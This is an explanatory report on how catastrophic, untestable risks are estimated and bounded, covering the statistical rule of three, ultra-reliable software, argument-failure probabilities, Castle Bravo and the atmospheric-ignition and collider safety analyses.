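# Deciding about catastrophes that cannot be tested in advance: evidence, argument and precaution

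## Why some outcomes cannot be tested in advance

Some decisions depend on whether a very large harm will occur, but nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question. People usually learn about dangers by testing them on a small scale. Engineers load a beam until it breaks, and drug companies give a new compound to a few hundred volunteers before selling it to millions. Nobody can test a nuclear war this way, or a reactor accident that might happen once in ten million years. Governments, firms and scientists still have to decide, using methods from statistics, engineering, philosophy and law.

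In this report, an *untestable outcome* is one that nobody can observe in a trial before the decision, because the trial would itself risk the harm or would have to be impossibly large. A *catastrophe* is harm on a very large scale that nobody can undo or compensate. An outcome can be untestable without being catastrophic. One example is a slight rise in mutations from faint radiation, and scientists have worked out how large an experiment would have to be to detect it.

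### Four obstacles to a trial

Some outcomes cannot be tested in advance because the test would itself be the catastrophe. One example is whether smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war would darken the sky and ruin harvests. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who said in a 1983 broadcast that theories about the end of the world do not allow experimental verification, "or at least, not more than once". Physicists faced the same problem with the first atomic bomb and later with particle colliders.

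Other events are too rare to observe in any feasible sample. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg gave the example of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimate its probability by drawing a tree of the ways component failures could combine and adding the failure rate of each component. The result might be one accident per reactor in ten million years. To check that figure directly, they would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and even then they could expect only one accident. Weinberg also distrusted the figure because nobody can prove that the tree includes every way a reactor could fail.

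A system may also exist only once. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had to estimate what Khrushchev would do. There was only one Khrushchev and one such crisis, so Kennedy had no set of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency.

Finally, there may be nobody left to record the result. Human extinction has no observed frequency, because it has not happened. Rowe and Beard add that catastrophes that leave no observers are underrepresented in the historical record, an effect known as the anthropic shadow. Anyone who consults the record belongs to a species that survived, so they will find no extinction of that species in it, however large or small the past danger was.

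A single danger can present several of these obstacles at once, as nuclear war does. More effort can reduce only some of them. Larger samples and faster tests make rarity less of a problem, at least in principle, but researchers could not study a second Khrushchev or observe human extinction after the fact, however much money they had.

### What a clean record can prove

Rarity is the obstacle that arithmetic describes best. Suppose that a device fails with the same probability p at every trial, that the trials are independent, and that n of them have passed without a failure. A device with failure rate p would produce such a run with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the run, set this probability at 5 per cent:

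(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing a run without failures. Statisticians call 3/n the upper 95 per cent confidence limit, and they call this approximation the "rule of three".

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular disaster in the operating theatre. Drug safety researchers use it too. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* used it in planning a study of an inhaled painkiller. Finding no liver harm in 1,250 patients would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000, or one in 417.

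Such a figure is a *risk bound*, an upper limit on a probability, but it is easy to mistake for an estimate of that probability. A run of 1,250 unharmed patients would give no reason to think that the painkiller injures two people in a thousand. The bound depends mostly on the size of the trial. Suppose one drug has harmed none of 100 patients and another has harmed five of 10,000. Anyone who compares the bound for the first (3 per cent) with the estimate for the second (0.05 per cent) will prefer the second, despite its known injuries, chiefly because its trial was bigger.

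Combining several bounds also compounds their pessimism, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative", and recommends that analysts use all the available information and carry the whole range of uncertainty into the decision.

### A billion hours without a failure

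The usual requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure to establish this by testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The requirement is still sensible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that it leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. The requirement formally excluded software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable wherever engineers quantify the other risks.

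In the same year, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated the testing time for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a laboratory testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing ten copies at once, about the most that budgets allow for such expensive equipment, would cut the wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would still take 114 years.

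Fixing faults as they appear improves a program, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found and fixed first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the total time on test after the 40th failure was about 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After the 130th failure, it was about 70 times.

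Redundancy looks more promising, but the gain depends on errors being independent. In a redundant system, three teams might write separate versions of a program, with the output decided by majority vote. If each version errs once in a million runs, and the errors are independent, two versions will err together about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independent errors would produce.

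A test with no joint failures does not prove that the versions fail independently. Suppose that a single version fails once in 100,000 hours and that joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing will most likely pass without a joint failure. Engineers who take this as proof of independence will estimate a system failure rate several hundred times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini also express the limit in terms of belief. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for T hours without failure should put the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure at T/(T + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of 1,000 more is one half, and the chance of a million more is about one in a thousand. For even odds on a billion more hours, the observer must already have seen a billion. Only very strong prior confidence changes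 this. To be confident of a million failure-free hours after testing for 1,000, the observer practically needs to have that confidence before testing begins.

Such confidence has to come from a source other than the test, such as the record of the development method. That record is usually short. If a method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, and the observer again began with no opinion, the same kind of reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next. Those are respectable odds, but the remaining 1 in 12 chance of failure is far above one in a billion. Strigini returned to the subject in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), which calls the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are improbable enough for operation to be authorised "so often wrong".

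### Questions that science can state but not answer

Weinberg called questions of this kind *trans-scientific*. They are questions of fact and can be stated in the language of science, but science cannot answer them. His opening example was radiation. High-dose experiments on mice show that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies then accepted, would raise the rate by half a per cent. Detecting that rise directly would require about eight billion mice at 95 per cent confidence, and 195 million even at 60 per cent.

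The number of mice needed rises steeply as the effect gets smaller, because it is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many mice. Weinberg considered raising the dose about thirtyfold, to five rem, but the experiment would still have required about ten million animals, and the results would have been difficult to extrapolate from mice to humans.

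Estimating the low-dose effect from the high-dose one is no safer. Weinberg mentions indirect evidence that the effect at low doses grows with the square of the dose. If that holds, and 30 roentgens still double the rate, the rise at 150 millirems, the dose the public receives, is one part in 40,000, which is 200 times smaller than the straight line gives. Experiments at the higher dose cannot distinguish the two curves, because they agree there. More mice would narrow the range, but, as Weinberg stresses, no finite experiment can prove that anything is totally harmless.

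Weinberg used the term "trans-science" broadly, applying it also to the behaviour of individuals and to questions of value, such as which branch of science deserves money. His essay appeared in *Minerva*, and a letter to the journal, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions that are inherently unanswerable with those that science cannot answer at present. The objection is fair, because a better way of counting mutations would reduce the number of mice needed, but no instrument will let anyone observe that humans have gone extinct.

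Weinberg thought the category mattered because it affects who should settle a question. In the controversy over supersonic airliners, he left the link between sunlight and skin cancer to scientists. He thought formal hearings with cross-examination might help with the question of how engine exhaust affects the ozone layer, for which there was less direct evidence. He considered the decision whether to build the aircraft at all to be political.

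In arguing against fears of human extinction through AI, the investor Marc Andreessen dismisses claims without testable hypotheses as religious speculation and asks for extraordinary proof of extraordinary claims. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out his case premise by premise. Weinberg's mice answer the first objection well, because whether 150 millirems raise the mutation rate is a matter of fact even when nobody can afford the experiment. But the objection is still partly fair against anyone who cannot name an observation that would make the feared outcome less likely. The demand for extraordinary proof raises a separate question about how much evidence an action requires.

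### Deciding without the test

An invented example introduces the remaining terms. A crack appears in an old dam above a town. Draining the reservoir would cost the owner $20 million, and a burst would cost $10 billion. Suppose engineers have records of 10,000 dams of the same type with the same crack, and ten of them burst within a year. Decision theorists call this situation *risk*, because the outcomes are clear and each has a probability. The probability of a burst here is one in 1,000. The *expected loss*, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, is $10 million, half the cost of draining. By this measure, draining is worth the cost if the probability of a burst is above one in 500.

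If the dam is the only one of its design, the owner can still list the outcomes but has no reliable probabilities for them. This is *deep uncertainty*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls "decision-theoretic uncertainty". A clean record from loosely similar dams helps little. If there are 300 of them and none has burst, the upper bound on the probability of a burst is still 1 per cent, five times the threshold for draining. Lowering the bound to that threshold, one in 500, would take 1,500 dams without a burst. Under *ignorance*, even the list of outcomes is incomplete. For example, water may be seeping into an unmapped mine gallery, and the ground under the town may give way while the dam holds.

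The owner can err by draining a dam that would have held, which is a *false alarm*, or by leaving full a dam that then bursts, which is a *missed danger*. In this example the missed danger costs 500 times as much. It is also much easier to recognise afterwards, because everyone can see a burst dam, while an empty reservoir doesn't show whether the dam would have held. An owner who drains the dam and is accused of panicking may therefore never be able to prove otherwise.

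Waiting for better information about a cracked dam means leaving its reservoir full for now, and that option has an expected loss like any other. The Wingspread statement of 1998, a well-known formulation of the precautionary principle quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action". No action can mean going without the benefits of a new technology or keeping the reservoir full behind a cracked dam.

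Decisions also differ in how precise a probability they require. Rowe and Beard observe that an insurer may need an accurate figure, while an official who must choose between two dangers needs to know only which is more likely, and groups that have to coordinate can sometimes manage with an upper bound they all accept. The owner of the dam needs to know whether the probability is above or below one in 500. No test can show this in time, but an engineer can calculate an estimate, and the owner then has to judge how far to trust the argument behind it.

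## How far to trust a risk estimate that rests on an argument

Suppose that an engineer inspects the cracked dam and calculates a one in 100,000 chance that it will burst this year. Draining the reservoir is worthwhile only if that chance is above one in 500. The engineer's figure is the chance of a burst if the engineer's argument is right. The owner also has to consider the chance that the argument is wrong, because the engineer may have misjudged the rock under the dam or misplaced a decimal point.

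Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this problem into a formula. They worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and their main example was the safety of particle colliders. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument about it is sound. An argument is *sound* in their sense if its theory and model are adequate and its calculations are correct. *Argument failure* is the opposite case, in which the argument has a serious flaw and its stated probability no longer applies. The probability of the catastrophe is then

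P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". A risk assessment supplies only the first number, P(X | A). Its authors can allow for doubt about particular steps, but they cannot fully allow for doubt about the whole argument. That would take a further argument, which might have flaws of its own.

### From one in a billion to one in a million

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. The reader thinks the catastrophe is very unlikely even if there is a flaw, and puts that chance at one in 1,000 too. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is just under one in a billion. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in 1,000 times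 one in 1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed.

Even if the report's estimate had been one in a trillion, or zero, the reader's total estimate of the risk would still be about one in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report's argument is flawed.

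A reader who doesn't know how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument were flawed can still calculate an upper bound on the risk by assuming it would be certain. The probability then cannot exceed the reported figure plus the chance of a flaw, or about one in 1,000 in this example. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a work of legal scholarship, applies similar reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It concludes that the upper bound consists mostly of the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. This is correct for an upper bound, but using the same number as an estimate assumes that the Earth would be destroyed if the assessment contained any serious mistake.

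The correction matters only when the reported probability is very low and the stakes are high. An extra 0.001 percentage points makes no practical difference to a risk of 10 per cent, but it doubles a risk of 0.001 per cent. An additional one in a million chance of a house fire is too small to worry about, but the same additional chance of a billion deaths means an expected loss of 1,000 lives.

One might object that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the probability as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree that it can. The formula gives a weighted average, so the answer always lies between the probability if the argument is sound and the probability if it is not. When the first is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it. A confident prediction of disaster has plenty. Take an argument that gives disaster a probability of 0.9. If the argument has a 0.7 chance of being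 sound, and disaster would have a probability of 0.05 without it, the result is

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.645

Allowing for doubt has reduced the forecast by more than a quarter. People who question a reassuring report because it may have hidden flaws therefore have to accept that their own warnings may have them too, and discount those warnings in the same way.

### Where an argument can break

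Risk analysts usually separate doubt about a model from doubt about the values, or parameters, that they put into it. Ord and colleagues find this too crude, because it leaves out plain arithmetical mistakes and failures of the underlying science. They divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity and builds a model from it, deciding which bodies to include and what masses, positions and speeds to give them. The astronomer then calculates the asteroid's path. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct, then

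P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

If the theory, the model and the calculation each have a 99.9 per cent chance of being sound, the argument has about a 99.7 per cent chance. The formula treats calculation errors as independent of errors in the theory and the model. This is reasonable because a slip in arithmetic is about as likely in a good model as in a bad one. The theory and the model only have to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes, but not for the orbits of electrons.

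A trivial calculation error can ruin a project. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because a piece of Lockheed Martin's software used imperial units, while NASA's software was written for metric ones. Some errors also stay hidden for years. A bug in a standard search routine in the Java programming language went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only in searches of very large lists.

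Ord and colleagues illustrate model failure with Castle Bravo, the hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Its designers were expert physicists who knew that the stakes were high. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, but the bomb yielded 15. They had the right physics, but their model of the reactions left out the contribution of lithium-7, a form of lithium in the fuel that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

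Kunkle and Ristvet's history *Castle Bravo* (2013) cites a radiotelegram sent 11 days before the test, in which the designers gave an upper limit of about 15 megatons, a yield they did not expect but thought safety planning should allow for. (The Nuclear Weapon Archive puts their maximum at 8 megatons.) William Ogle, who led the scientific task group, planned aircraft distances for an even higher yield. The best estimate was badly wrong, but the safety limit held, and Kunkle and Ristvet think Ogle's caution may have saved lives.

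Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that the islands would have received fallout even at the expected yield, because the size of the cloud does not depend strongly on the size of the explosion. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud fairly similar to Bravo's. At a briefing the night before Bravo, the planners had discussed Rongelap, one of the nearest inhabited atolls, and concluded that no fallout should reach it. If Kunkle and Ristvet are right, the islanders were exposed because the fallout forecast was wrong, and predicting the yield correctly would not have protected them.

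Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is the usual example of theory failure. Kelvin treated the Earth as a solid ball that began uniformly hot and had been cooling from the surface. The cooled outer layer of such a ball thickens over time, so the older the ball is, the less steeply its temperature rises with depth. From the measured rise of about 36°C per kilometre, Kelvin calculated an age between 24 million and 400 million years. He later settled on about 20 million. The true figure is about 4.5 billion. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactivity, a source of heat that nobody knew about when Kelvin made his calculation.

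American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) rejects this explanation. Radioactive decay produces about half of the heat that now leaves the planet, but it produces it throughout 2,900 kilometres of mantle. In 100 million years, conduction can draw heat from only the outermost 100 kilometres, so including radioactivity would hardly have changed Kelvin's answer. His mistake was to assume a rigid interior. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry showed that if the inside of the Earth flows and mixes, it can keep the surface layers warm for two or three billion years. Perry needed no new physics, so Kelvin's error was a model failure.

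Kelvin's estimate of the Sun's age is a better example of theory failure. He calculated that the Sun could not have shone at its present rate for more than 100 million years, because gravity was the only plausible source of its energy known before the discovery of nuclear fusion.

### How often arguments fail

To support the one in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the example, Ord and colleagues first looked at retractions. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large biomedical database. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate by Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

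To estimate how often people make calculation errors, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where staff do simple sums with lives at stake. Across several studies, a median of about 5 per cent of drug administrations involved an error, and between 15 and 40 per cent of those errors concerned the dose, so the dose was wrong in about 1 or 2 per cent of cases. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better. They settle on an estimate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations.

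Rates of retraction, nursing error and statistical error are weak proxies for the reliability of a safety report. Fraud accounted for up to 38 per cent of retractions between 1982 and 2002, and biomedicine may have a different error rate from physics. A nurse on a busy ward works under very different conditions from a physicist who has months to check a result. Most importantly, an error need not change the conclusion. García-Berthou and Alcaraz found flaws in about 11 per cent of the statistical results they sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, but most came from rounding and copying.

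Safety reports on colliders also get far more checking than an ordinary paper. A reader made this point in a comment on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, a blog post by the security specialist Schneier (2009) that reproduces the abstract of *Probing the Improbable*.

Famous blunders are also a poor guide to how often experts are wrong, because people remember them for being wrong. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to a different set of examples, discusses the physicist Enrico Fermi, who called something a "remote possibility" before it happened. If Fermi meant a 10 per cent chance, he may have been well calibrated, but we would need an unbiased sample of his predictions to know.

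The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in the United States, had been running for five years when two researchers, Tegmark and Bostrom, found a serious gap in the argument for its safety. They repaired it and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. This one case is evidence against the view that safety reports almost never contain flaws, and also against the view that a flaw usually means danger.

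This evidence is enough to rule out one in a billion as the chance that a long scientific argument contains a flaw. But we can't tell from it whether the chance for a particular report is one in 100 or one in 100,000, and the final risk estimate changes in proportion to that chance.

### Thirty steps and a thousand deaths

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to an earlier analysis of RHIC, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be

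1 − 0.9999^30 ≈ 0.003

or 0.3 per cent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives a shorter example, part of a safety argument for an AI system with only seven components. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, an assessor needs about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component.

Ord and colleagues write that the 0.3 per cent would "easily overshadow the risk estimate". This comparison skips a step, because 0.3 per cent is the chance of an error and two in a billion is an upper limit on the chance of a disaster. The 0.3 per cent first has to be multiplied by the chance of disaster given an error. The product exceeds two in a billion if that chance is above about one in 1.5 million. Their conclusion therefore stands unless someone can justify a lower figure.

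For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, leaving aside future generations. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine, the probability of disaster must stay below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in ten million. They generously assumed that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. Dividing the first probability by the second shows that the collider would meet the limit only if the chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, was below 0.15 per cent. With a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, it would have to be below 0.015 per cent.

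They stressed that the numbers were illustrations, and they did not claim that the collider was likely to destroy anything. They complained that nobody had argued for a figure below 0.15 per cent. They wanted people from outside theoretical physics to help estimate the risk and decide how many expected deaths would be acceptable.

### What a second argument adds

Nobody can reduce the chance of a flaw to zero, but Ord and colleagues suggest several ways to lower it. Other people can repeat the calculations. If the theory also predicts smaller, more common accidents, researchers can check those predictions against the record. A "red team" can try to demonstrate a danger while a "blue team" makes an objective assessment, with each criticising the other's work in turn.

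The most effective way to make such an estimate more reliable is to find a second argument that does not depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano took this approach for the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, giving three arguments about black holes in which the second matters only if the first fails, and the third only if the first two do.

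Multiplying the two arguments' chances of failure gives the chance that both fail only if the failures are independent, as with redundant software. Suppose each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and one tenth of that chance comes from an assumption they share. That assumption is wrong in 1 in 10,000 cases, and both arguments then fail together. The chance of a double failure is therefore about 100 times the 1 in 1,000,000 that multiplication gives.

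Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied this effect in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. They modelled two arguments, or "legs", for the claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The first leg is a test record in which the *oracle*, the procedure that judges each response, found no failures over many runs. The second is a formal check that the program matches its specification. The first leg is worthless if the oracle is wrong, and the second if the specification is wrong. Someone who misunderstands what the system should do may well get both wrong.

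In one example, each leg of the argument alone left a 12 per cent doubt about the claim, and the two together left 4.5 per cent. Combining them reduced the doubt substantially, but not to the 1.4 per cent that multiplying the two doubts would have given.

Another example shows how much depends on whether flaws in the specification and the oracle coincide. An expert is 80 per cent sure that the specification is correct and has seen 4,602 tests without a failure. Given this same evidence, the remaining doubt is 0.022 per cent if the oracle is always right in the cases where the specification is wrong, but 9.8 per cent, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases.

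Passing every test can even reduce confidence in a system. Littlewood and Wright describe an observer who starts out 99.6 per cent confident in the claim, sees 17,921 tests without a failure, and ends up 67 per cent confident. The observer had expected even a good system to fail about seven times in that many tests. The absence of failures makes it more likely that the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, is missing them, and if the oracle is broken, the system may be too. Littlewood and Wright leave open whether experts judging real systems would ever hold such beliefs.

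Kelvin also had two arguments, one for the age of the Sun and one for the age of the Earth. Their results agreed, which probably strengthened his confidence in both. Both relied on the assumption that there was no undiscovered source of energy, but that assumption ruined only the estimate for the Sun. The estimates agreed even though the one for the Earth was wrong for a different reason.

### The number nobody knows

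The hardest quantity to estimate is P(X | not-A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Several of Schneier's readers thought this made the method unworkable. One wrote that chaining unknowable probabilities produced "illustrative, but utterly uninformative answers", and he wanted to separate dangers like meteor strikes, for which there are data, from those that physicists have only imagined. Another pointed out that if one paper in 10,000 is wrong and he published a proof that no pink unicorn would impale him, his chance of being impaled would not be one in 10,000.

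Choosing 50 per cent because nothing favours either outcome is arbitrary, since the number depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. *What are the odds?* (2025), on the risk of human extinction from AI, gives an example. It starts with a 50 per cent chance that a second safeguard will work if the first has failed. But the second safeguard might take either of two equally likely forms, one of which cannot work once the first has failed. The chance of success then falls to 25 per cent, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

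Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what value to use for the collider. But they argue that a rough range is often enough, and that anyone who wants to go ahead should state and defend a value that makes the risk acceptable. The formula therefore shows what still needs an argument.

Suppose the dam's owner thinks there is a one in 20 chance that the engineer's argument has a serious flaw. Draining is then worthwhile if the chance of a burst, given a flaw, is above about 4 per cent, so the owner only needs to know whether the chance is above or below that figure. If the argument fails, the owner has roughly the same evidence as before the engineer arrived, a record of 300 loosely similar dams with no bursts. That record gave an upper bound of 1 per cent on the chance of a burst, which would put the overall risk at about one in 2,000, a quarter of the level at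 which draining becomes worthwhile.

This works only if those dams are a fair guide and the flaw does not itself suggest a higher risk, as a second crack that the engineer missed would. For the pink unicorn, the other evidence is overwhelming, so the failure of one proof changes nothing. A new kind of experiment is harder to judge, because there may be little other evidence if the main argument fails.

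### Pencils and self-doubt

Ord and colleagues argue that the method does not forbid every action just because nobody can ever rule out disaster. They use the example of dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to do so, and the expected losses from the two choices cancel.

One of Schneier's readers objected with an invented example, the "pencilet", a theory that a pencil dropped fast enough will turn all matter in the universe into pencil. He assumed a one in 10,000 chance that physicists are wrong to dismiss the theory and, if they are wrong, a one in ten chance that it is true. With six billion people alive, that comes to 60,000 expected deaths for every dropped pencil.

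The joke has a serious point, because any numbers can be put into the formula. The pencilet is absurd because its inventor gave no reason to believe the one in ten. Saying that the dangers cancel out also requires judging that they are equal on each side, which is much harder for a collider than for a pencil. Another reader suggested that *not* running the collider might cause extinction, if humanity later needed technology that its discoveries would have made possible. Anyone who applies the formula to an experiment should therefore also apply it to cancelling the experiment.

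Ord and colleagues claim that their method could mislead only if decision theory itself were flawed, which is too strong. The formula follows from the axioms of probability, but it still gives bad answers when the probabilities put into it are inaccurate.

The last objection is that the method's own argument may be flawed. Its inventors accept this and calculate the consequences. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and readers should take the reported risk of one in a billion at face value, and a 10 per cent chance that one in a million is the better figure. The weighted average is about one in ten million, so even this much doubt about the method lowers its estimate only tenfold and leaves it at 100 times the reported risk.

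The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to a crank's argument. If a pamphlet puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 100, and a reader gives the pamphlet a one in 1,000 chance of being correct, it alone adds one in 100,000 to the reader's estimate. That is 10,000 times the figure in the careful report. The most alarming argument tends to dominate this kind of average unless the reader gives it a very small probability of being right. A reader can justify doing so only by examining the proposed mechanism and the evidence against it.

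## Bounding a risk from calculation and natural events

Physicists have more than once had to examine whether an experiment could destroy the world before running it. Since they could not test this directly, they needed a substitute. One is a calculation that makes pessimistic assumptions wherever the facts are uncertain and still leaves a safety margin. Another is evidence from natural events that have already created the same conditions many times.

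### Igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would set off nuclear fusion in the air. The atmosphere is mostly nitrogen. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to fuse, the energy released might fuse more of them, and the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Hans Bethe, later head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the probability was very low. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the physicists could not call ignition impossible, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

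Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after the first test, in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. Fusion heats the nuclei in the air, and the nuclei pass some of that energy to the electrons around them. The electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can sustain itself only if fusion produces energy faster than the X-rays carry it away. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and called the ratio of loss to production the *safety factor*. When it is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

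Where they lacked data, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic calculation, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react every time they touch and that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most they thought at all likely. The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, but never below about 1.6, which it reached just above 10 MeV. That temperature is more than 100 billion degrees, while Wiescher and Langanke write that a bomb heats the air to only a few million. Starting a reaction at 10 MeV would also require heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius. A bomb would have to fission about 1,500 tonnes of material to do this, even if all the energy went into the air. The bomb in the first test contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

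A margin like this allows for errors in the quantities that the calculation includes, but not for a process that it leaves out. Eight years later, the designers of Castle Bravo left out a process involving lithium-7. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged a "distant probability" that some more complicated form of burning could sustain itself, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In an October 1945 letter, Teller had told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

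In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered. Fusion turned out to be less likely than the 1946 report had assumed, so the safety margin was wider. In 1979 Weaver and Wood, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that a self-sustaining explosion in the oceans would require 20 times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961, yielded 50 megatons.

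### Compton's three in a million

The best-known figure for this risk comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in the *American Weekly* in 1959. According to the summary in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his reason: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

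Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced this number. The 1946 report gives no probability of catastrophe, and nobody could derive one from it. A safety factor of 1.6 means that fusion would have to produce energy 60 per cent faster than the pessimistic estimate before the reaction could sustain itself. To turn that factor into a probability, someone would have to judge how likely the estimate is to be wrong by that much.

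In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe replied that the analysis was definitive and did not allow any meaningful statement about probabilities. He suggested that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large", although that is itself a statement about probability. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said of the danger in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

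Bethe had good reasons to trust the physics in the calculation. Any remaining risk came from the chance that the calculation had missed something, and nobody estimated that part of the argument-failure formula. Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that he did give the figure of three in a million. If Compton meant it, he thought the bomb project could justify a real chance of destroying humanity only up to about that level.

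### The strangelet scare

In July 1999, shortly before the RHIC collider was due to start at Brookhaven, *Scientific American* printed a comment by the physicist Frank Wilczek. He mentioned strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter, and compared them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes any ocean it touches. He called a disaster "not plausible", but journalists took up the story. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on the danger.

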